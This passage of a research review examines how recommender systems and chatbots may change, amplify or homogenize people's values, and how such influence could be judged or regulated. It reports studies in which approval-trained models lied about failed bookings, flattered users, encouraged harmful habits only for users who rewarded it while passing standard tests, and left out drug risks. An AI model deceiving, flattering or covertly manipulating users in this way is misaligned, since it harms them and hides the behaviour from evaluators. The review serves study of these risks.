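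The penalty favored content that would also have suited users' original preferences and those they would have developed from seeing random content. It protected users well but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company competing for attention might not accept.

In both simulations, a "preference" is just what someone would click on at that moment. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The simulations change only short-term wants, such as a taste for one kind of video.

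### Are short-sighted systems safe?

Many recommenders that companies use consider only short-term results. Twitter's ranking system in 2023, for example, predicted how a user would react to each tweet. In the video service example, a system like that never shows narrow content, so it never changes what the woman wants.

But it could still take advantage of a change that began elsewhere. If a friend sent her three of the narrow videos, her chance of clicking on the next one would be 55%. The short-sighted system would then show her only narrow videos.

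The way a company develops its algorithms can also reward long-term influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, for instance by changing its users. In one experiment, simulated agents played a game in which cooperating lost them half a point in the current round but gained them a full point in the next. The researchers trained the agents to count only the current round, so the agents should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training they almost never did.

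The researchers then added a second layer of training, which ran many agents side by side and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Cooperation became common when there were many agents. Agents that had cooperated earlier tended to have higher scores by the time they were compared, so the second layer copied them, even though their own training gave no weight to the future. Similarly, a company that tests several versions of a feed for a few weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement could tend to select a version that happens to make users easier to please.

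Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service, where the second layer made recommendations more accurate but changed readers' interests faster and further. They assumed that seeing an article increases interest in its topic, so the simulation shows only that the second layer can speed up such a change. Readers could also leave the service, and after a few hundred steps nearly everyone who still used it was usually of one type. A real platform's audience could also become more extreme because moderate people leave, and someone who surveyed its users every year might mistake this for a change in people's values.

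Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that platforms were increasingly optimizing for long-term engagement, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. This can also help users. A system that optimizes only for immediate clicks will show clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can account for disappointed users clicking less later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons, but they conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

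### Which preferences should count?

If making the system look less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, developers could try to choose a better score. This is difficult because a person who changes will judge the same content differently afterwards, as Carroll and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper, so the developer must decide which judgment to use.

In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing one would make him want to see more. He would rate the first at −100 and each later one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three. Showing him none scores 0, so a system that maximizes the total over three or more steps will convert him.

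If the developer used Bob's original preferences instead, the system would leave him alone. But if he already believed in conspiracies when he joined, the system would keep him believing, even if he later began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgment counts. Each either rewards some influence people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

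An assistant that serves its user's old preferences might also prevent her from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models personal assistants that each keep a running estimate of what their user values. At every step, the estimate moves towards the user's current values, and her values move towards the estimate because she relies on an assistant that uses it. Suppose the importance she gives to achievement has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4 since she had a child, but the estimate is still 0.8. If the strength of the assistant's influence is 0.1, it raises the importance she gives to achievement by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.04 at that step. The more slowly the assistant updates its estimate, the longer it keeps pulling her back towards her old values.

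Tomašev and colleagues assume that assistants have this influence and don't try to measure it. If assistants do have it, it would be easy to miss, because a questionnaire would show only that a user's values had stayed much the same.

### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A chatbot's developer can use a thumbs up the way a platform uses a click. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that repeatedly trained small language models to earn approval from simulated users, played by other language models. The training reliably produced harmful behaviour. For example, a model would claim that a failed flight booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what had happened.

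In another test, the model acted as a kind of therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users would reward it for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in the information it had about them, and it encouraged their habits while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language showed no difference between this model and the original. A company that checked only average behaviour could miss the problem.

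Attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training made little difference. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began to talk users out of travelling instead.

These models mostly exploited preferences that users already had. One test came closer to Russell's argument. In it, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug, and those who did it had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. None of their tests involved real users, partly for ethical reasons.

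In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, had probably weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. Among the rated Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, risky ones received a higher share of thumbs up than average, so training on such ratings without safeguards would probably produce more risky conversations. Neither case shows that a model learned to change people so that they would give better ratings.

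### Is there evidence from real platforms?

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate people's preferences in practice. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues has since shown that a real feed can change political opinions, partly by leading people to follow new accounts. But it doesn't show that X's algorithm promoted posts because changing people's opinions would make them click more. If the algorithm was still scoring each post by users' likely reactions to it, the change in opinions is more simply explained as a side effect.

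To conclude that optimization had favored the change in preferences, researchers would also need to show, at minimum, that users became more engaged because their preferences had changed, and that the system would have recommended different things if preferences couldn't change. Showing the second would probably require access to the platform's training process.

Changing what people want may also bring today's recommenders too little benefit to be worthwhile. A platform can gain a lot by better predicting what someone already likes, and the extra clicks from slowly changing her tastes may be too few to distinguish from normal variation in her clicks. Sometimes a user who seems to have changed has only learned something. If a woman who has always loved jazz finds a new jazz channel and watches it every day, she has become easier to predict, but her tastes haven't changed.

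Russell's argument is sound as an account of what could happen, but there is no direct evidence that it has already happened on a large scale. The argument also concerns clicks and political views rather than deeper values, which usually take years to change. An optimizer would have difficulty connecting a post with its effects several years later.

### When someone wants the change

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, the computer engineer Wei Dai considers AI systems much more capable than recommenders and distinguishes accidental from deliberate corruption of human values.

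An AI system could change its user's values by accident even while serving that user faithfully. Image-recognition software can fail badly on pictures unlike those it trained on, and people can design pictures that fool it. Dai sees no reason to think human values lack similar weak points. An AI system that searched for whatever its user most enjoys or approves of might find a new addiction, or a very persuasive but wrong moral argument. People can protect themselves by thinking twice about what attracts them, but this fails when they reason their way to the conclusion they already wanted.

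People may also struggle to agree on what counts as corruption. *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, a later reply to Dai, notes that the same change can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another.

Deliberate corruption of values becomes a problem when many AI systems serve different owners, because each owner has an incentive to use AI to shift other people's values for the owner's benefit. Dai thinks attack will be easier than defence. An attacker can check whether the targets now do what he wants, which gives an optimizer a clear measure of success. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, which is much harder to measure. Covert attempts look weak so far. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot with hidden instructions barely moved opinions on basic income, but those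 instructions were fixed rather than optimized against users' responses.

Developers influence people's values more openly, because they have to decide how a model should handle moral questions. In 2022, for example, researchers at Anthropic described a way to train a model to criticise and revise its own answers using a written list of principles, which they called a constitution. They aimed to make the model helpful and harmless, not to change its users' values. But in the GPT-4o experiments, a chatbot given moral principles changed how people judged dilemmas, so a developer's choice of principles might affect users even if the developer doesn't intend it to. Developers also have a commercial reason not to let a chatbot push a view, since users who notice may stop using it.

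Governments have tried to shape people's values since long before AI. Kanwal and Tran cite schools that teach fairness and tolerance, and public health services that treat the wish to smoke as something to change. China's government has applied this approach to chatbots. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. The measures also ban content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

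These rules show that a government intends models to reflect official values, but its aim may be more to stop chatbots from changing citizens' values than to change them itself. The rules' effect on citizens' values, if any, is hard to study because schools, newspapers and television in China promote the same values. The rules also cover every public chatbot in the country, so researchers cannot compare these users with a similar group whose chatbots are not covered.

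## Could AI make a whole population's values more alike?

China requires every public chatbot in the country to follow one official list of values. Chatbots could also favour the same values without any government requiring it. Hundreds of millions of people ask a handful of AI models for advice, and if those models share values, their users might slowly come to agree with the models and so with each other. This would be value homogenization, a reduction in the variety of values that people hold or express.

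In the earlier example of four people's achievement scores, convergence meant that the scores became more alike, as distinct from amplification or a shift. Moving people's values in the same direction isn't enough to produce convergence. Rahman and colleagues found that chatbots did this without making people's values detectably more alike.

There is good evidence that people's writing is becoming more alike in style, some evidence that the values they express are becoming more alike, and almost none that the values they hold are. These three claims are easy to confuse.

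### Do rival models favour the same values?

Researchers have mostly found that AI models have similar leanings. If each model had its own, people who used different models might drift apart in their values. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2023 study compared models with American opinion polls and found that those tuned on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, high-income, well-educated Americans. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that compared five GPT models with surveys from many countries. The models' values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, even when the prompt named a different culture. Researchers quoted in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* call this outlook "WHELM", for Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male.

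*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave users in ten countries on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (most group-oriented) to 5 (most individualist). On average, the advice scored 0.76 points higher than people's answers to the World Values Survey, converted to the same scale. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. The advice became more group-oriented when users named their country, but not by enough to close the gap. On one dilemma, about challenging a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey answers.

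Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata suspects that the models have learned outdated stereotypes of Japan. But Japan had the most individualist survey answers of the ten countries, so models that gave everyone the same advice would produce a similar pattern. The size of the gaps is uncertain, because a score of 3 that a language model gives to advice may not mean the same as a 3 converted from survey answers.

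*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scores depend heavily on the test. The researchers gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible options. Reframing the scenarios could move a model's score by more than a fifth of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than claims about how far a model's values are from those of a country's population.

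*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a Chinese one, DeepSeek-V3.2. Each had to choose between two options in 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o had already labelled the main value behind each option. When two kinds of value conflicted, all three models chose "benevolence and connection" least often, and they preferred "exploration and growth" to it. If the woman with the job offer asked all three, she might well get the same advice each time, to go. The study shows that the models resemble one another, but it doesn't show whether they differ from their users, because it didn't compare their choices with what people would choose.

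### Writing that sounds alike

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; work later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) analysed more than 880,000 texts, mostly Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. The researchers scored how complex each text's language was and tracked month by month how much the scores varied. After ChatGPT's release, the variance fell in all three collections. Among the abstracts it had already been falling, but then fell faster. The amount of AI-written text also helped predict later changes in variance among stories and abstracts, but not among news articles, perhaps because editors already enforce a common style.

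Other things changed in those years, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They had three models polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. This generally reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%. One model slightly increased the variance when asked to correct the abstracts' grammar, though that could be due to chance.

Polishing texts with a chatbot also hid clues about who wrote them. Software trained to guess an author's party was less accurate on the polished texts, and it more often mistook Republicans for Democrats. But the rewritten texts kept most of their original meaning, so people who polish their writing with a chatbot could end up with similar prose and still disagree.

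In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research on whether the effects go beyond style. In one study, Indians who used AI to help them write about topics such as food wrote essays more like Americans', with fewer references to local rituals and symbols. In another, people who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas, in more detail, but the ideas varied less across the group. The review lists the long-term effects on thinking as an open question because researchers haven't followed people for long enough.

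Texts can also become more alike while the opinions in them seem more extreme. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, which the writer could edit. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing how each was written. They rated the AI-assisted paragraphs as more alike on 22 of 29 measures. They also rated the AI-assisted writers as 7.8 points out of 100 more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their politics. All three models changed readers' impressions in the same directions.

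### When a rewrite changes the values

Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025), in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, tested whether AI changes the values people express. They asked Indians and Americans to write constructive comments on Reddit threads about same-sex marriage or Islam. They then told GPT-4 each writer's country and stance and had it rewrite the comments to be more constructive. They compared 218 pairs of comments, using Schwartz's ten values to label the passages that expressed a value.

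| Value | Share of labelled passages in original comments | Share in rewritten comments |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 33% | 45% |
| Benevolence | 10% | 19% |
| Security | 16% | 10% |
| Conformity | 6% | 2% |
| Tradition (opponents of same-sex marriage only) | 27% | 8% |
| Universalism (opponents of same-sex marriage only) | 20% | 47% |

The rewriting mainly changed the values expressed in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam, bringing them closer to those in supporters' comments. It didn't significantly change the values supporters expressed. In an earlier part of the study, 7% of the labelled passages in comments supporting same-sex marriage expressed tradition, about the same share as in opponents' comments after rewriting.

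When rewriting changed the values in opponents' comments, it also made the stance more neutral or supportive in 89% of cases. One Indian participant argued that same-sex marriage would harm the country's heritage and culture. GPT-4 rewrote the comment to say that legalising it "wouldn't necessarily impact India's culture or heritage".

The researchers then showed pairs of comments to 180 other people, who chose the one closer to their own values. Each person saw only pairs whose original author shared their country and stance. Among Americans, supporters of same-sex marriage chose the rewritten version 68% of the time, and people with a favourable view of Islam chose it 75% of the time. Opponents chose the human version slightly more often than the rewrite, 57% of the time on same-sex marriage and 53% on Islam. Indian opponents of same-sex marriage were close to evenly split, and Indian opponents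 of Islam showed no clear preference. Opponents therefore chose the rewrites nearly half the time, even though the rewrites often softened or reversed their side's position. Some readers may have been choosing the better-written comment, since several mentioned its wording or its respectful tone.

This is direct evidence that AI can make expressed values more alike, but the instructions probably contributed. The researchers asked for comments that promote "understanding and progress in conversation rather than conflict", which is easier to do by appealing to tolerance than to tradition. They also produced 116 of the 218 rewrites themselves, so the original commenters could not reject those. They tested only one model, which is now old, on two topics.

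The direction of the change also depends on the task. GPT-4 added benevolence to comments about minorities, while the models that Chen and colleagues tested tended to choose against benevolence in personal dilemmas. A population influenced in both ways might become more tolerant of strangers and less attached to friends and family.

### From expressed values to held values

The Indian participant presumably still opposes same-sex marriage. But his values might change if he came to believe what the chatbot wrote for him, as people in the autocomplete experiments moved towards opinions an AI system had suggested. They might also change if he read hundreds of rewritten comments and concluded that hardly anyone else cares about tradition. Students in a study by Maio and colleagues changed how they ranked values after reading a made-up account of their classmates' values, so a false impression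 of what others value could have some effect.

No study has shown that the values of people who use AI have become more alike. Testing this would take a large study. If scores follow a bell curve, researchers would need about 700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% narrowing in the spread of scores. With 50 people per group, they could reliably detect only a narrowing of about a third or more.

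### Would more agreement be a good thing?

In the newspaper column *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, the historian Stephen Mihm (2026) makes an optimistic case that AI may partly reverse polarization. In the 1950s and 1960s, most Americans got their news from a few broadcasters. Cable television and the internet then let people choose outlets that suited their politics, and polarization grew. Mihm argues that chatbots may counter this trend because they give the most likely answer based on their training data, and that answer tends to be moderate. He compares chatbots to Walter Cronkite, the CBS news anchor known for his neutrality.

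Mihm cites a report from the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, which found that chatbots gently rejected theories of election fraud. Mihm also cites a study in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, which found that people who discussed politics with chatbots tended to moderate their views. If feeds are pushing people apart, a shared source of facts could offset some of that without anyone's values having to change.

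However, the most common view in a model's training text may not be the middle of public opinion, and developers change a model's answers with further training. In the rewriting study, only the opponents' comments shifted, so the two sides didn't converge on a midpoint. People in Röttger and colleagues' study seemed more extreme when AI helped them write, which could make the public look more divided than it is.

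Even real agreement has drawbacks. Mihm warns of groupthink, because models favour conventional wisdom over minority views, and he notes that the broadcasters of Cronkite's day marginalised dissenters. Dehghani and his colleagues made a similar argument in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, summarises their concern as a loss of collective wisdom and of the ability to adapt. When people think differently, some may notice a mistake the others share. This matters for values too, because a chatbot that reflected the conventional wisdom of a slave-owning society would have defended slavery, and the society would have needed its dissenters to change course.

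### How a view could become locked in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when models learn from people who have learned from models. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that one set of ideas becomes dominant and stays that way, while the alternatives dwindle or disappear.

In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system all try to estimate the same unknown number. In each round:

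1. Each person takes a new, imperfect measurement.
2. The AI system combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result.
3. Each person combines the announcement with their own measurements.

People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI system learns from these overconfident estimates and repeats them to everyone in the next round.

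Whether this leads to lock-in depends on trust. Let n be the number of people, a the weight the AI system gives to each person's estimate, and b the weight each person gives to the AI system's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group locks in to a wrong answer if:

n × a × b > 1

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.05. If everyone becomes one unit more confident, the loop returns 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 units to each person, then about 0.06, and the feedback fades. If both weights are 0.2, the loop returns 4 units, then 16, then 64. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the growing feedback soon outweighs them, and the group becomes more and more certain of an answer based on its early errors.

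With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI system averaged its users' views, a would be 1/n, and the condition would become b > 1. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI system more than themselves. The model also assumes that there is a correct answer, which questions about values may not have.

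Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with opinions written in ordinary language. A small language model played 100 people who each held a view on a question, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read everyone's views and announced a summary. On all four questions tested, the simulated people converged near one extreme, whereas Mihm would expect them to converge in the middle. But they were all copies of one model, were told how far to trust the authority, and received no new evidence.

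The researchers also analysed about 838,000 real-world conversations with ChatGPT models over a year, measuring the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. At each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, the trend turned downwards, as the hypothesis predicts if new versions have learned from recent users. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The study also measured what people wrote about, which can become less varied even if their values don't change.

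### What could keep values varied?

Models that adapt to each user could keep people different, for example by helping a traditional man make a traditional argument. Qiu and colleagues reply that personalization only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. But separate echo chambers don't make people more alike, so Qiu and colleagues in effect concede the point about homogenization, although a risk of amplification remains. Their formula also suggests that lock-in is harder with a single user. When n = 1, lock-in requires a × b to exceed 1, so either the user or the AI system has to trust the other more than itself.

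However, personalization would have to work better than it has in these studies. GPT-4 was given the writers' countries and stances and still changed their arguments. Shahid and colleagues suggest letting users set how much weight a rewrite gives to different values.

Competition between models could also preserve variety if the models had different values. Didenko and colleagues describe state-funded projects to build national models, partly because governments don't want to depend on foreign values. If these models reflected local values, people might become more alike within each country while countries stayed distinct or grew further apart. So far, though, Shahid and colleagues cite research finding that models built in China and India often drift towards moderate positions and miss much of what is distinctive about those countries' cultures.

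Users can also change or reject what an AI suggests, but many don't. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, writers edited the AI's paragraph 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, often because they felt it expressed their opinion better. Most disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme, but in a follow-up study, warning people about this didn't make them edit more. These were paid participants writing about randomly assigned policies, and they might take more care with personal writing. People who accept a chatbot's paragraph about policy may also still ignore its advice about their marriage.

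## When is such influence wrongful, and what would limit it?

Even if AI changes people's values, the change isn't automatically wrong. Parents, teachers, friends and novels change people's values too, often on purpose. Aristotle thought moral education should train people, through habit, to want the right things, and Kanwal and Tran point out that modern moral psychology and democratic theory have kept the idea. Nobody has original values to protect, either, because everyone's values formed under influences they didn't choose.

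Suppose Maria talks with a chatbot about her job and her parents most evenings for eight months. Her relatives expect her to look after her parents and expect much less of her brothers. At the start, family matters more to her than anything else, and she spends every Sunday with her parents. The chatbot takes her side in most disagreements, asks about her needs more often than her mother's, and treats the Sunday visits as a problem to manage, though it never argues that family is unimportant. By the end, Maria visits once a month, cares more about her career than her family, and says she is happier.

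Some people will see the change in Maria's values as a loss, and others will see it as an escape from an unfair burden. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes what people want from work, care and obedience, so we shouldn't take existing preferences at face value. If they are right, a chatbot that protected Maria's original values would also preserve any effects of inequality in her upbringing. A useful test has to identify wrongful influence without assuming that either her old values or her new ones were correct.

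### Judging the change by its result

The simplest rule is that an AI system should serve its user's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects this rule for general-purpose assistants. People's preferences depend on context and change over time, so it's unclear what serving them means once they have changed. If Maria started in January, an assistant serving her January preferences would remind her about Sunday lunch, while one serving her September preferences would help her book a work trip.

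Sharma and colleagues use a different standard, authenticity, which requires a person's judgments to fit her own values. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI system that substitutes its judgment for the user's risks disempowering the user even if it is meant to help. They accept some deference, such as when children defer to their parents or adults choose to defer.

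This standard works well early in Maria's story. Suppose the chatbot tells her in February that skipping her mother's birthday is healthy, and she agrees, although she still values family above everything. Her judgment doesn't fit her values. By September the standard no longer helps, because her judgments fit the values she now has. But Sharma and colleagues describe how such episodes could compound. Someone who acts on a judgment that isn't really hers ends up in circumstances that reflect it, and may lose herself over time, as some people do in relationships. So we could look for the wrong in the early steps, even if the result looks authentic.

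That depends on whether people discover their values or construct them. Kanwal and Tran think people construct preferences, including values, through interaction with other people and with tools. If so, there may be no fact about what Maria truly valued beyond what she valued at each moment.

Kanwal and Tran propose several conditions, including coherence, which means that a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values should support one another. In their example, someone works to support his family, but the work grows until it undermines that commitment. He could restore coherence by working less or, unfortunately, by caring less about his family. Their formula adds up the conflict between these layers over time, and either change would lower the total. Maria may well be more coherent in September than she was in January.

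### Judging the change by how it came about

Other researchers look at how the change happens. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that some value changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She thinks legitimacy depends largely on how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

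A man who suspects that religious faith may have merit, and attends services for a year to find out, directs his own conversion. A man doesn't direct his conversion if a sect deprives him of sleep and separates him from his friends, even if he ends up with the same beliefs. Maria's case is somewhere in between. She chose to open the chatbot each evening and could have stopped at any time. But she wanted help with her week, not a new view of her family, and she couldn't correct the gradual change in that view because she hadn't noticed it.

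The duty not to prevent legitimate change also matters, because it would forbid a chatbot from holding Maria to a role she had good reasons to leave.

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They argue that telling these apart requires two further kinds of preference. A meta-preference is a preference about what one's preferences should be. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. Maria might have a meta-preference for feeling less bound to her parents, but still object to software causing that change by taking her side night after night. Franklin and colleagues think that satisfying her wish to change doesn't excuse ignoring her objection to the method.

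They also draw on existing accounts of what makes a method objectionable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. The philosopher Ben Colburn objects to covert influence because it leaves people unable to understand correctly why they have a preference. Colburn's account seems to fit Maria, who may believe that she outgrew her parents' demands without realising how consistently the chatbot agreed with her. But under his account, much ordinary influence also seems objectionable. A boy who absorbs his father's ambition probably doesn't understand where it came from either.

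Some philosophers and economists would instead ask what Maria would want if she had full information and time to reflect calmly. Franklin and colleagues reply that choosing those conditions is itself a value judgment. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. Maria might trust what she feels at her mother's hospital bedside more than a list of pros and cons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold AI systems to standards suited to their role, much as we judge doctors and lawyers. A general-purpose assistant would have to meet the ideal of a good assistant, and everyone affected would have a say in what that ideal includes. A good adviser on family disputes would presumably ask how the parents see things, which Maria's chatbot rarely did. An auditor could notice this omission in the first week, without knowing what Maria would eventually value. Agreeing on the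 standard is difficult, because some people think a good adviser reminds a daughter of her duties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this approach as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for it.

### Limiting how far a system can move someone

Another of Kanwal and Tran's conditions is a limit on the amount of influence. They compare a person's expected preferences while using an AI system with her expected preferences under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If G(t) is the gap between the two at time t, the system must satisfy two limits:

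G(t) ≤ the maximum gap, at every t

G(0) + G(1) + … + G(T) ≤ the total influence budget

Suppose someone could estimate how important family would be to Maria, on a six-point scale, with and without the chatbot.

| Time | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Gap | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 months | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 4.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
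| 8 months | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

With a maximum gap of 0.5 and a budget of 1.2, the chatbot would break both limits at eight months.

The formulas don't quite do what Kanwal and Tran intend. They describe the first limit as a cap on the speed of change, but it caps the size of the gap, so an overnight change of 0.5 would satisfy it. The budget counts a small permanent change again at every measurement, so whether a system passes depends on how long it is measured. A constant gap of 0.1, measured every two months, would exceed a budget of 1.2 after 26 months.

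Setting the baseline is the hardest part. Nobody can observe what Maria would value if she had never used the chatbot, so a developer would have to estimate it from similar people who didn't use it. Group averages would also miss opposite changes that cancel out. Choosing a baseline also involves a moral judgment. Kanwal and Tran concede that "no intervention" is an inadequate baseline when a user's existing path involves harm, such as addiction or discrimination. They suggest comparing educational software with a human tutor, and Maria's chatbot could be compared with a thoughtful friend. They leave the baseline and the size of the limits open, and they haven't tested the scheme.

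### Can a changed person judge the change?

Maria says she is happier. Many people would accept that as enough, since she is an adult and it's her life. Kanwal and Tran include a condition of this kind, called reflective endorsement. It requires that a person looking back not be too dissatisfied with the path she took, and in their formula she judges that path by the preferences she has at the end.

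But Maria may endorse the change only because she has changed. A chatbot that had altered her values even more might have won even stronger approval. Regret is an unreliable warning sign for the same reason, since a thorough enough influence removes the values that would have led her to regret it. Training a system to maximise endorsement would make the problem worse, because the system could score well by changing people so that they approve.

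Letting Maria decide by the values she held in January doesn't solve this. She would have rejected the change, but a man who grew up despising another ethnic group might also have rejected losing his prejudice. Carroll and colleagues examined a stricter rule, under which a system may act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, whichever set of preferences they might have. Kanwal and Tran object that a system following such a rule would often do nothing.

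There are better replies, though none is complete. One is to ask people in advance which kinds of influence they accept. Maria could say in January that she wants the chatbot to challenge her about work but not to take sides about her parents. The later change can't have affected that answer. She doesn't need to foresee the result, just as a patient can agree to therapy without knowing how she will feel afterwards. But her upbringing could still have shaped what she agrees to.

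Another reply is to check the facts. Kanwal and Tran require that a system not increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend. If Maria visits her mother less because the chatbot wrongly convinced her that her mother was faking an illness, something has gone wrong whatever Maria now thinks. This check doesn't depend on her values, but it would miss a chatbot that told her only true things and left out her mother's side.

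Someone could also show Maria what happened, for instance that the chatbot supported her in nine of ten disputes, and ask whether she still approves. Dismay would be good evidence against the influence, but approval would be weaker evidence in its favour because her new priorities may also affect how she judges the process.

Endorsement is therefore more useful for ruling out a change than for proving it legitimate. The chatbot's conduct during the change is more reliable evidence, and other people can examine it without sharing Maria's old or new values. Judging by conduct will still permit some changes for the worse that came about by fair means, but we accept such changes when friends or books cause them.

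### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

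Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It requires materially distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but not a deceptive technique. Loneliness isn't listed, though a court might treat some isolated people as being in a specific social situation.

These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets them, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes as non-binding. A draft of the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* says the bans are meant to protect people's autonomy and well-being, including from AI systems that "reduce individuals to mere tools for achieving certain ends".

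In some respects the bans are broad. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), they can apply even if no human intended to deceive anyone, as long as the system uses manipulative techniques. That could cover a model that learned to manipulate users during training. The law firm Freshfields reports that the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Under the guidelines, chatbot providers should build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before release. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

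But the guidelines also call for a narrow interpretation, partly because the fines are so high. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion", which broadly means persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The EU AI Act's *Recital 29* says that lawful commercial practices, such as ordinary advertising, don't in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

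The ban in Article 5(1)(a) would probably not cover Maria's chatbot:

| What the ban requires | Maria's case |
|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Advice that usually took her side |
| An appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | She knew the main facts each time she decided |
| A decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken | Dozens of small decisions over eight months |
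| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | She is content, though her parents may be lonely |

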